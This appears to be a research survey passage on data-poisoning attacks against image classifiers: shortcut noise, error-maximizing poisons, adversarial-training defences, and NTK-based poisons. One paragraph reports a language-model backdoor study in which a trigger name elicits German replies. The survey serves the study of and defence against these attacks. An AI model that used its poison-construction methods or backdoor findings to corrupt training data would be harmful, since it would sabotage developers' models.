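The last row of the table is evidence that linear separability is not necessary either. In an *autoregressive* pattern, each value is a fixed weighted sum of nearby earlier values. Suppose the noise is a row of numbers. In class A, each number is twice the previous one minus the one before that, which gives rows such as 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, 3, 1, −1. In class B, each number repeats the one two places earlier, as in 1, 4, 1, 4. The first two numbers are random, so two rows in the same class can look different.

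A small filter that doubles the previous number, then subtracts the one before it and the current one, gives zero everywhere on class A but 6 at the third position of the class B row. A convolutional network can easily learn this filter because it slides small filters across the whole image.

A linear model cannot learn it. If the starting numbers are as likely to be negative as positive, every row is as likely as the same row with all its signs reversed. Reversing those signs also reverses the sign of a linear model's weighted sum, so in both classes the sum is positive as often as negative.

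For images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues apply such a rule in a 3-by-3-pixel window, with one rule for each colour channel and a different set of rules for each class. They build the noise without a surrogate or any images, and use the same ten sets of rules for three datasets. To show how simple the noise is, they set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand to classify it perfectly.

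Mix-Up, which blends training images, raised accuracy under error-minimizing noise from 27% to 43%, but accuracy under autoregressive noise stayed at 11–12%. A filter that outputs zero on autoregressive noise still does so when blending weakens the noise, so the pattern remains just as recognisable.

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the linear test with more attacks. A linear model fitted the noise from every poison except the autoregressive one with almost 100% accuracy. On the autoregressive noise it reached only 39.6%, lower than its 53.9% on clean images.

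Researchers tested whether linear patterns cause the damage. They trained a linear classifier on the poisoned images, removed the ten directions it used (one per class) from every image, and trained a ResNet-18 on what was left.

| Poison | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | 90% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 26% | 88% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 14% | 90% |
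| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 25% | 65% |
| Autoregressive noise | 14% | 13% |

Removing ten directions out of 3,072 undid nearly all the damage from the synthetic and class-wise noise, which is strong evidence that a linear shortcut caused it. The same procedure had no effect on the damage from the autoregressive noise. The partial recovery from sample-wise error-minimizing noise is harder to interpret, because the classifier was trained on whole images and may have missed some of the noise.

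The shortcut explanation is therefore more plausible if "simple" means easy for the victim to learn rather than strictly linear. But this weaker version is harder to test in advance, because the surest way to find out whether a network learns a pattern easily is to train it.

### Useful features that the victim still learns

A victim model with low accuracy may have learned useful features that its last layer does not use. To check, the 2023 study froze the feature extractors of poisoned ResNet-18s and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. An extractor with random weights gave 36% accuracy, so a score well above 36% means the victim learned something about the content of the images.

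| Poison used to train the extractor | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
| --- | --- |
| None (random weights) | 36% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 34% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 40% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 43% |
| Autoregressive noise | 59% |
| Class-wise random pixels | 67% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 70% |

Error-minimizing noise comes closest to stopping the victim from learning image content at all. With autoregressive noise and random pixels, the networks learned useful features in the first few epochs but lost them as training continued, apparently because the shortcut displaced them.

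Low test accuracy does not prove that a model has learned nothing from poisoned photographs, which matters to people who hope to protect theirs. But refitting the last layer is of limited use for getting around the poison. In the autoregressive study, ResNet-18s trained from scratch on 5,000 clean images alone reached 81%, higher than any score in the table. The table's scores also come from the best training epoch for each poison, which a developer could identify only with clean test data.

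### Poisons that victims learn quickly

If a victim learns the shortcut before it learns the content, the speed of learning should matter. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested this with 25 poisons for CIFAR-10, including optimised noise, coloured blocks and smooth random patterns. They trained a ResNet-18 on each poison for 100 epochs and compared how soon the training loss first fell below 0.5 with the network's peak accuracy on clean test data. Networks that learned the poison faster had lower peak accuracy.

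Peak accuracy is a stricter measure of a poison's effect than final accuracy because developers often use *early stopping*, keeping the version of the model that does best on validation data. A network trained on a strong error-maximizing poison finished with 8% accuracy but had peaked at 57%. When the poison was a pattern of four coloured blocks per class, accuracy never rose above 25%.

The example with cats and dogs behaves the same way. If the noise value is 1 instead of 2, the model's score from the noise initially grows a quarter as fast. The product $ab$ then has time to become positive and ends at about 0.004, which is enough to classify clean images correctly.

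The experiment shows a correlation, and the poisons differed in more ways than how quickly the victims learned them. It also used only ResNet-18 victims. A pattern that one network learns quickly may take another longer to learn, as the results for class-wise random pixels on VGG-19 and EfficientNet suggest. To transfer, a poison presumably needs a pattern that many architectures learn quickly.

The same study found that success in evasion does not predict success in poisoning. The researchers also tested the altered images on four networks trained on clean data. These networks misclassified only 12% of the images with class-wise random pixels, yet a ResNet-18 trained on those images ended with 12% accuracy. They misclassified 91% of the images from an attack that combined recolouring, warping and pixel changes, but a ResNet-18 trained on those images still reached 80%. The success of these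 poisons depends on whether the pattern helps the victim fit the training labels, which is not a requirement for evasion.

### What a small share of clean images does

These poisons become much weaker if even a modest part of the training set is clean. The next table gives results from Yu and colleagues for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second column shows the accuracy when the developer trains only on the clean images.

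| Share of images poisoned | Clean images alone | With error-minimizing images added | With synthetic-noise images added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | – | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.0% |

For separable noise, He and colleagues list accuracies of 13.5%, 86.3% and 92.9% when 100%, 80% and 50% of the data is poisoned. These figures exactly match those of Yu and colleagues, so they probably don't come from a separate experiment. For ResNet-50, He and colleagues list 14.9%, 88.1% and 93.2%.

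The example with two content weights shows why the damage disappears. If a fifth of the images have no noise, the model cannot fit them with $v$, so training on them keeps adjusting $a$ and $b$ until $ab$ reaches 1. The model can then fit the noisy images too only if $v$ returns to zero, which means it no longer uses the shortcut.

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy with these poisons must therefore control nearly the whole training set, which few attackers do. The poisons work better for data owners, because adding the poisoned images to the clean ones raises the victim's accuracy by at most about three points over training on the clean images alone. Autoregressive noise can even make the added data harmful. When 5% of the images were clean, a ResNet-18 trained only on them reached 75% accuracy, but adding the other 95% with autoregressive noise lowered its accuracy to 63%.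 Results varied considerably between the four networks behind the 63% figure, but accuracy also fell, from 81% to 76%, when 10% of the images were clean.

The share of poison within each class seems to matter more than the share overall. When Yu and colleagues poisoned every image in just one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy was about 3% on that class and 95% on the others. Huang and colleagues poisoned every image of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face recognition dataset. The trained model recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. A person who can alter all their own photographs may therefore be protected even though nearly all the training data are clean.

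Clean data can instead strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports this effect for traits that a language model learned from poisoned fine-tuning data. In one experiment, the trait was replying in German and the trigger was a name in the prompt. Clean examples strengthened the trait most when they closely resembled the poisoned examples but lacked both the trigger and the trait. Removing the names from all the examples reduced the rate of German replies to 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

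The shortcut explanation can account for both results. A model learns from clean examples what to do when the pattern is absent. This defeats an availability poison, because the test images never contain its pattern, but it can help the model associate a backdoor's unusual behaviour with its trigger.

### Vision transformers and learners that do not use labels

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and compares them, so it might not learn the patterns that convolutional networks learn easily. The first results suggested that transformers partly resist availability poisons. In the autoregressive study, a transformer trained on error-minimizing noise reached 41% accuracy, compared with 21–32% for six convolutional networks. He et al. also found 41% accuracy for a transformer that started from pretrained weights.

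The 2023 study found more damage than the earlier one. Its transformer reached 85% accuracy with clean data, 25% with error-minimizing noise and 29% with synthetic separable noise. With class-wise random pixels it reached 30%, compared with 74% for the transformer in the earlier study. The main reason may be the size of the noise. Changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8 levels gives noise with a length of about 1.7, while the earlier study limited the length to 1. Both studies limited autoregressive noise to a length of 1, and their results for it were similar, at 20% and 17%.

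Poisoned transformers also kept more useful features. With a new last layer, they beat a transformer with random weights by at least 7 points for all eleven poisons in the 2023 study, including error-minimizing noise.

Changing the victim's task may protect it more than changing its architecture. A face *verification* system compares the feature vectors of two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. Huang and colleagues poisoned the photographs of 50 people and found that verification still worked well for them, though less well than for others. The feature extractor had learned general facial features from more than 10,000 other people and could apply them to these 50. Verification accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing only when the researchers poisoned the entire dataset.

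*Contrastive learning* trains the feature extractor without labels. The extractor learns to give similar features to two cropped and recoloured copies of one image and different features to copies of different images. A pattern that predicts the class does not directly help with this task, and class-wise noise cannot distinguish two images in the same class. A useful shortcut would have to identify the individual image and survive the cropping and recolouring. This suggests that noise built for classifiers should transfer poorly to contrastive learners, although sample-wise noise might still provide a shortcut.

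Recent work still mostly tests classifiers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) compares a kernel-based poison with later ones and finds that error-minimizing noise and synthetic separable noise both do more damage. It leaves the effect of kernel-based poisons on unsupervised learners to future research.

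## Non-robust features and adversarially trained models

Most networks learn synthetic shortcuts, even though these are unrelated to the content of natural images. An older explanation of transfer, first proposed for evasion attacks, is that tiny changes to an image can add or remove patterns that distinguish the classes in natural data. Networks trained separately on similar data would learn the same patterns and therefore respond to the same changes.

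### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these patterns *non-robust features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also non-robust if the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input reverses this tendency:

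$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\big]<0.$$

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple model with both kinds of feature. For example, one strong feature might average 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, while 300 weak features average 0.1 and −0.1. Each feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1/3. The strong feature alone classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly, and the sum of the weak features does even better. But if an attacker can shift every feature by 0.2 towards the other class, the weak features' averages switch sign, and a classifier that uses only those features gets almost every input wrong. The strong feature's averages shrink only to 0.8 and −0.8, which still gives 99.2% accuracy.

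Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered data, so it has no reason to avoid the weak features.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether natural images contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues made a tiny change to each training image so that an ordinary network put it in a different class. They then relabeled each image as that class. To a human, the images look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

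| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class version of ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, if all dogs are labeled "frog", the visible dog predicts the training label perfectly, so a network that relied on it would misclassify every dog in the test set. The networks still did much better than chance, so they must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for natural photographs.

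When the new labels are random, the visible content should be useless for predicting them. However, Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh, who found that the changes contain a little information about robust features, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy in the second row.

### The same features in different networks

Non-robust features give a simple explanation for why evasion attacks transfer. If two networks rely on the same fragile feature, an attack that reverses it to fool one will also fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on images they had altered using a ResNet-50 and relabelled class by class. Evasion attacks built on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned best from these images. This fits the explanation, although five is a small sample for a correlation.

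Some evasion attacks don't seem to use such features. Nakkiran built perturbations that do not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such attacks "adversarial bugs", meaning they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The hypothesis therefore explains transferable attacks better than it explains evasion attacks in general.

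A poisoning attack requires only that the victim can learn a non-robust feature during training, because the poison can strengthen the link between that feature and a label. An evasion attack works only if the victim already relies on the feature.

### Error-maximizing poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used evasion attacks directly as availability poisons. They trained a surrogate on clean data, fixed its weights $\hat\theta$, and altered every training image to raise the surrogate's loss:

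$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\hat\theta).$$

The images keep their correct labels $y_i$. This avoids the two-level problem, because the attacker doesn't have to predict how retraining on the poison will change the model.

This *untargeted* version pushes each image towards any wrong class. In the *class-targeted* version, the attacker chooses a wrong class $g(y)$ for each class $y$ and pushes all its images there:

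$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,g(y_i);\,\hat\theta).$$

Both versions are meant to lower overall accuracy, so the second is still an availability poison despite its name. On CIFAR-10, for example, the second version pushed aeroplanes towards "cat" and frogs towards "truck". The table shows the accuracy of victims trained from scratch on poison generated with a ResNet-18.

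| Poison | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | VGG19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Untargeted, 4 levels | 40% | 34% | 43% | 41% | 53% |
| Class-targeted, 4 levels | 24% | 21% | 21% | 23% | 28% |
| Untargeted, 8 levels | 6% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Class-targeted, 8 levels | 7% | 7% | 6% | 7% | 7% |

When each pixel can change by up to 8 levels, the untargeted and class-targeted poisons do similar damage on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, the untargeted poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 67% to 37%, while the class-targeted one lowered it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images from many classes towards the same few wrong classes. The added features would then predict little about an image's label, so the victim could ignore them. Results for the untargeted poison also vary more from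 run to run, and the figures for it come from one of the better runs.

Matching the surrogate's architecture to the victim's did not help. When Fowl and colleagues built the untargeted poison on five different networks, ResNet-18 was the best surrogate for every victim. A VGG19 victim had 21% accuracy when the poison was built on VGG19, but only 11% when it was built on ResNet-18. In gradient matching, by contrast, VGG11 was a much better surrogate than ResNet-18. One possible reason is that an error-maximizing poison mainly needs strong features of the wrong class, and some surrogates yield stronger ones than others. The strength of the attack on the surrogate also matters, since poison from a one-step attack left ResNet-18 with 76% accuracy.

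### Natural features or arbitrary shortcuts

These poisons could also be working as shortcuts, since Yu and colleagues' linear model could predict the labels from the noise alone. The victim learns the noise under both explanations, but the effect on clean test images differs. Clean images don't contain an arbitrary shortcut, so the victim has little to base its predictions on and should make errors with no particular pattern. If the noise is instead a natural feature, it is still present in clean images, and the victim has learned to connect it with the wrong label.

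The victims' errors support the explanation based on natural features. A victim trained on aeroplanes with added cat features, all labelled "aeroplane", should mistake real cats for aeroplanes. Fowl and colleagues found that their victims confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked on the surrogate. These systematic errors also explain accuracies of 6–7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The victims did just as badly on the clean versions of their own training images, although they classified the poisoned versions almost perfectly.

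Relabelling the poisoned images can also distinguish between the explanations. If the noise consists of arbitrary patterns, changing the labels should not teach the victim anything about clean images. When Fowl and colleagues gave each poisoned image the label the surrogate predicted for it, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images rose from 6% to 79%.

That gain might have come from the surrogate's labels, which contain information about how it separates the classes, rather than from features in the images. As a control, Fowl and colleagues used the surrogate to label photographs of house numbers and trained victims on those. These victims reached 30–41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74–79% for victims trained on the relabelled poisons. The surrogate's labels therefore account for some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

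In a further test, they removed every photograph of a cat from the relabelled class-targeted data. The only images still labelled "cat" were altered aeroplanes, yet the victim recognised real cats. But it often classified clean frogs as trucks, the label given to altered frogs in the training data, so it had also learned from the visible content.

This is strong evidence that error-maximizing poisons contain natural features. But an availability poison can work without such features, since synthetic noise made without any images does similar damage. Both kinds of poison can transfer because victims of many architectures learn the added pattern, whether or not it also occurs in natural images.

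It is less clear whether error-minimizing noise consists of non-robust features. Lowering the loss of a trained surrogate would presumably strengthen features that the image's own class already has. But Huang and colleagues start from an untrained surrogate, which has not yet learned what distinguishes the classes, so their noise may be mostly arbitrary. The relabelling test cannot show whether it is, because the surrogate assigns the images their original labels.

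### Adversarially trained victims

*Adversarial training* replaces each training image with the worst version of it that the developer can find within some distance $r$, the *defence budget*:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\;\ell(x_i+\delta,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

In adversarial training, the developer recomputes the worst-case version of each training image as the model's weights change. A victim model of error-maximizing poison also trains on altered images, but the alterations are fixed, so the model can learn to use them.

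Researchers designed adversarial training to defend against evasion, but it also protects against availability poisons. If the attacker moved an image by at most $\varepsilon$, the clean image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one. With $r=\varepsilon$, training must therefore allow for the clean image, so the loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case loss on the poisoned image. A victim with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned images must then also have a low loss on the clean training images. Tao and colleagues gave a proof of this defence in an earlier paper.

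The defence works well in practice. Fowl and colleagues report that it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under the class-targeted poison from about 7% to 83%. He and colleagues later tried it on six poisons that had left ordinary victims with 10–21% accuracy:

| Poison | Accuracy with adversarial training |
| --- | --- |
| Error-minimizing | 82.0% |
| Error-minimizing with the sharpness step | 73.2% |
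| Error-maximizing | 80.3% |
| Error-maximizing with the sharpness step | 72.5% |
| Autoregressive | 78.7% |
| Synthetic separable | 75.2% |

Adversarial training on clean data gives about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the poisons still reduced accuracy by 3 to 12.5 points. The sharpness step roughly tripled the remaining drop in accuracy.

Adversarial training suppresses any pattern that a small change can reverse. It restored most of the accuracy lost even to synthetic and autoregressive noise, which contain no natural features, so the recovery does not show that the poisons consisted of natural features.

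This protection reduces accuracy and requires more computing time. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data from about 95% to 85%, and Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76% to 48% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Developers who don't suspect poisoning would rarely accept these drawbacks.

The argument about clean images also does not cover targeted poisons, because a victim can classify every training image correctly and still misclassify the attacker's target. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to poisoning more generally and reports that this successfully defends image classifiers against various attacks.

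### Poisons built for adversarial training

An attacker who expects adversarial training can build the poison to survive it. According to Tao and colleagues, Fu and colleagues (2022) did this by adding a third level to the min-min problem behind error-minimizing noise. The noise must keep the loss low even after the worst further change to the image:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{\lVert\delta'\rVert\le r}\;\ell(x_i+\delta_i+\delta',\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

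Tao and colleagues attacked the victim's robustness instead of its clean accuracy. In their model of strong and weak features, an error-maximizing poison shifts every feature against the label by $\varepsilon$, and a *hypocritical* poison shifts every feature towards it. The hypocritical poison resembles error-minimizing noise, but the attacker trains the surrogate beforehand. For one weak feature from the earlier example, with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the table shows the feature's average in the first class and how much of it the victim can still use once training allows for a worst-case change.

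| Training data | Average | Usable with a defence budget of 0.2 | Usable with a defence budget of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error-maximizing | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypocritical | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a defence budget of 0.2, the victim ignores the weak features in clean and error-maximizing data, as intended. In the hypocritical data, the shift cancels the defence exactly. After subtracting the budget, the strong feature, shifted to 1.2, averages 1.0 and each weak feature averages 0.1, the same as in clean data without any defence. The victim therefore learns the same classifier as it would from ordinary training on clean data. It still classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but its accuracy under evasion attacks of size 0.2 is about 0.05%, compared with 99.2% for a victim that uses only the strong feature.

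In this model, the attack works only because the weak features were already useful before poisoning. An arbitrary pattern would start from an average of 0, so a worst-case change of 0.2 would cancel the attacker's shift of 0.2. The pattern could survive only if the developer's defence budget were smaller than the attacker's bound. The two explanations therefore make different predictions about robust victims, at least for linear classifiers.

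The developer can respond with a larger defence budget. In the model, a budget of $\varepsilon$ plus the size of the weak features is enough, or 0.3 in the example. Tao and colleagues prove that $2\varepsilon$ is enough for any data, because every input within $\varepsilon$ of a clean image lies within $2\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version. They recommend about $1.5\varepsilon$ to $1.75\varepsilon$ in practice. The developer has to guess the attacker's bound to use this advice, and a larger defence budget would probably lower clean accuracy further.

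Wen and colleagues (2023) proposed another approach, EntF. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes the attack as making different classes share features, either by pushing images away from the average feature vector of their own class or by pulling them towards that of the nearest other class. The survey presents EntF as a challenge to the consensus that a poison can hardly harm an adversarially trained victim whose defence budget is at least as large as the attacker's bound. The argument about clean images does not rule out such harm, because it implies good results only if the victim reaches a low worst-case loss, which may never happen if the classes overlap in the poisoned data.

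Poisons can also make ordinary victims more fragile. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds noise that gives the victim's loss high curvature around each image. It builds the noise on a VGG16 and changes pixels by at most 3 levels. When a ResNet-18 was trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images, its clean accuracy fell only from 81% to 76%, but its accuracy under a standard evasion attack fell from 65% to 32%. A ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so the fragility transferred between architectures. The poison was less stealthy on VGG16 itself, which lost 14 points of clean accuracy.

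### Robust surrogates

An adversarially trained surrogate relies on few fragile features, so attacks on it have to change features that are harder to disturb. Other networks may be more likely to share these features. For evasion attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that a little adversarial training of the surrogate improved transfer, but too much reduced it.

*Defense That Attacks* compares ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates on a larger scale, using four surrogate and eight victim architectures. The table shows the victims' average accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

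| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates did better against both robust and non-robust victims, and their advantage was much larger against robust ones. The results for the two kinds of victim are not directly comparable, because adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unattacked images.

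The attacks in that test changed pixels by up to 16 levels. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that changes this large can lower accuracy just by damaging the image, even if the surrogate and victim share no sensitivity, and they recommend limiting changes to 4 levels. They found that attacks transferred weakly between an ordinary and a robust network with the same architecture, and more strongly between robust networks with different architectures. For evasion attacks, matching the victim's robustness may therefore matter more than matching its architecture.

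Fowl and colleagues ran a controlled test of this with poisons. They built error-maximizing poison on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and trained ordinary victims on it:

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | VGG19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 82% | 78% | 80% | 81% | 86% |

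Poison made with the robust surrogate was almost useless, even against a victim with the same architecture. Fowl and colleagues attribute this to robust networks using different features. A simpler explanation could be that a change of 8 levels often fails to move an image into another class on a robust network, so the poison contains only weak features of the wrong class. *Defense That Attacks* found the opposite for evasion attacks on ordinary victims, but there the attacker could make changes twice as large.

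The test does not show whether slight robustness would help, because it used a single robust surrogate and Fowl and colleagues do not say how large its defence budget was. Tao and colleagues did vary the surrogate's robustness, but for hypocritical poisons and adversarially trained victims. Their best surrogate was trained with a defence budget of $0.25\varepsilon$, a quarter of the attacker's bound. A possible reason, based on their model, is that the features that survive the victim's training are weak but not infinitely fragile, so a surrogate trained to resist very small changes would learn them while ignoring more fragile ones. A slightly robust surrogate therefore seems to be better for poisons aimed at robust victims, as it is for evasion. It is not known whether the same holds for ordinary victims, or for targeted poisons and backdoors.

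## Infinite-width networks as surrogates

An attacker who wants a poison to work for many random initializations normally has to train many surrogates and unroll each one's training to predict how it responds to the poison. For extremely wide networks, a single formula can replace both steps.

### A formula for the average trained network

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network's output on an input $x$ and $\theta_0$ its random starting weights. The network's *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) compares two inputs:

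$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

A small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ in proportion to $k(x,x')$, so the kernel measures how strongly learning about one image affects the output on the other. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random weights and changes during training. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) explains that as the layers get wider, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends on the architecture but not on the data, and stays constant throughout training.

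If such networks train by gradient descent on squared loss with learning rate $\eta$, their average prediction after $t$ steps is

$$\bar f_t(X_{\text{test}})=K_{\text{test,train}}\;K^{-1}\,\big(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\big)\,Y.$$

The average is over all random initializations. $Y$ contains the training labels, and $K$ contains the kernel values, or similarities, for every pair of training images. The factor $I-e^{-\eta Kt}$ gives the share of the labels that the network has fitted by time $t$. It follows from the training rule, in which the outputs $u$ on the training images start at an average of zero and change at the rate $\eta K(Y-u)$. $K_{\text{test,train}}$ contains the similarities between test and training images and extends the fitted values to the test images. $K^{-1}$ corrects for similarities among the training images, so that ten near-copies of one image do not count ten times.

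The networks' average prediction can have a lower loss than the networks have on average. If two networks give an image with label 1 the scores 2 and −2, their average prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1, while their own squared errors are 1 and 9. The networks' average loss is never lower than the loss of their average prediction, which helps an availability attacker, who wants a high loss. An attacker who wants a low loss, as in a backdoor, can't rely on the average prediction in the same way, because the individual networks may have a higher loss.

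### Which patterns the network fits first

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of labels across the training set, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ determines how fast the network fits that pattern. By time $t$, the network has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of the pattern. At $\eta t=0.1$, it has fitted 63% of a pattern with eigenvalue 10 and 1% of one with eigenvalue 0.1.

For example, suppose the training set consists of two very similar photographs. Each has a kernel value of 5.05 with itself and 4.95 with the other, so the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1. If both photographs have the label 1, the network's outputs on them reach 0.63 at $\eta t=0.1$. If the labels are 1 and −1, the outputs reach only 0.01 and −0.01 by then, and they take a hundred times as long to reach 0.63 and −0.63.

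According to the formula, noise that makes the images in a class more alike can speed up learning of their shared label, which is a version of the shortcut explanation.

### The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used the formula to build a clean-label availability poison, known as NTGA. The attacker chooses a change $\delta_i$ to each training image to maximise the loss on clean validation images:

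$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(\bar f_t(X_{\text{val}}),\,Y_{\text{val}}\big).$$

The attacker computes both kernel matrices from the altered training images, so the gradient of this loss includes the effect of retraining. They then move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cut back any change that exceeds the bound, and repeat this ten times.

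The matrix $K$ has a row for every training image, which makes the calculation impractical for large datasets. Yuan and Wu therefore split the data into blocks and build the poison for each block separately. For CIFAR-10 they used blocks of 4,000 images. The table shows how block size affected the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim, which was 92% without poison. The surrogate was an infinitely wide, fully connected network.

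| Images per block | ResNet-18 accuracy | Time to build the poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 80% | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 | 50% | 3.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 40% | 34 minutes |

Poison built one image at a time had almost no effect. Yuan and Wu conclude that the changes to different images have to work together. This result also fits the shortcut explanation, since a pattern can predict a label only if many images with that label share it.

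### Accuracy of finite victims

The next table shows the victims' accuracy before and after poisoning when the surrogate was an infinitely wide convolutional network and $t$ was 8. The ImageNet task had two classes, a bird and a jellyfish, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Victim | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Two-class ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected network | 96% → 6% | 50% → 29% | 92% → 77% |
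| Small convolutional network | 99% → 18% | 78% → 41% | 96% → 80% |
| ResNet-18 | – | 92% → 33% | 99.8% → 89% |
| DenseNet-121 | – | 93% → 38% | 98% → 81% |

The poison transferred to much deeper networks that trained with a different loss and with random flips and crops. Even poison made with the fully connected surrogate, which has no convolutions, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 37% at its best setting. The attack was much weaker on ImageNet, even though the attacker could change pixels by about 25 levels there, compared with 8 on CIFAR-10.

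Yuan and Wu attribute the transfer partly to the fact that infinitely wide networks can approximate any function, so the surrogate can represent victims with any weights and architecture. This argument is weak because a network that can represent a victim's function won't necessarily learn it from the same data. They also offer evidence that the loss becomes a smoother function of the training images as networks get wider, which could help the attacker find poisons that transfer.

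But they did not build the same attack on finite networks of increasing width. Their main comparison was with DeepConfuse, which uses a finite surrogate and reduced accuracy to 41% on ResNet-18 and 55% on DenseNet-121. The two attacks differ in more than surrogate width, so the comparison doesn't show how much infinite width contributes.

### Choosing the training time

The attacker also has to choose $t$, the point in training at which the poison should do the most damage. On CIFAR-10, raising $t$ from 8 to 4,096 made the convolutional surrogate's poison slightly stronger against the fully connected victim, whose accuracy fell from 29% to 25%, but much weaker against ResNet-18, whose accuracy rose from 33% to 53%. Yuan and Wu suggest that convolutional networks learn faster from images, so the poison has to take effect earlier.

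With infinite $t$, ResNet-18 kept 81% accuracy. At this setting, the formula describes a victim that fits every pattern completely, including those with tiny eigenvalues. In simulations with the fully connected surrogate, the infinite-$t$ poison eventually did the most damage, but only after about a million steps. Developers who use early stopping would have stopped training long before that. An attacker who doesn't know the victim could reasonably choose a small $t$, since values from 1 to 64 gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

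A small $t$ also makes the attack easier to build. In their supplement, Yuan and Wu replaced the ten steps with one large step and reported little loss of strength. At $t=8$, the one-step attack left ResNet-18 with 32% accuracy, about the same as the ten-step attack. But for handwritten digits at $t=512$, the small convolutional network had 81% accuracy after the one-step attack and 19% after the ten-step attack. The smoothness that Yuan and Wu infer from the one-step results therefore seems to hold mainly for small $t$.

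### How the attack compares with other poisons

In 2026, Hapuarachchi and Xiong reviewed later work on NTGA and ran their own comparison on CIFAR-10. The table's first two numeric columns show clean test accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger poison. The last column shows how well a linear model could fit the labels of the poisoned images. The linear model reached 48% on clean images.

| Poison | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained VGG19 | Linear model, training accuracy |
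| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimizing | 31% | 72% | 100% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 32% | 12% | 100% |
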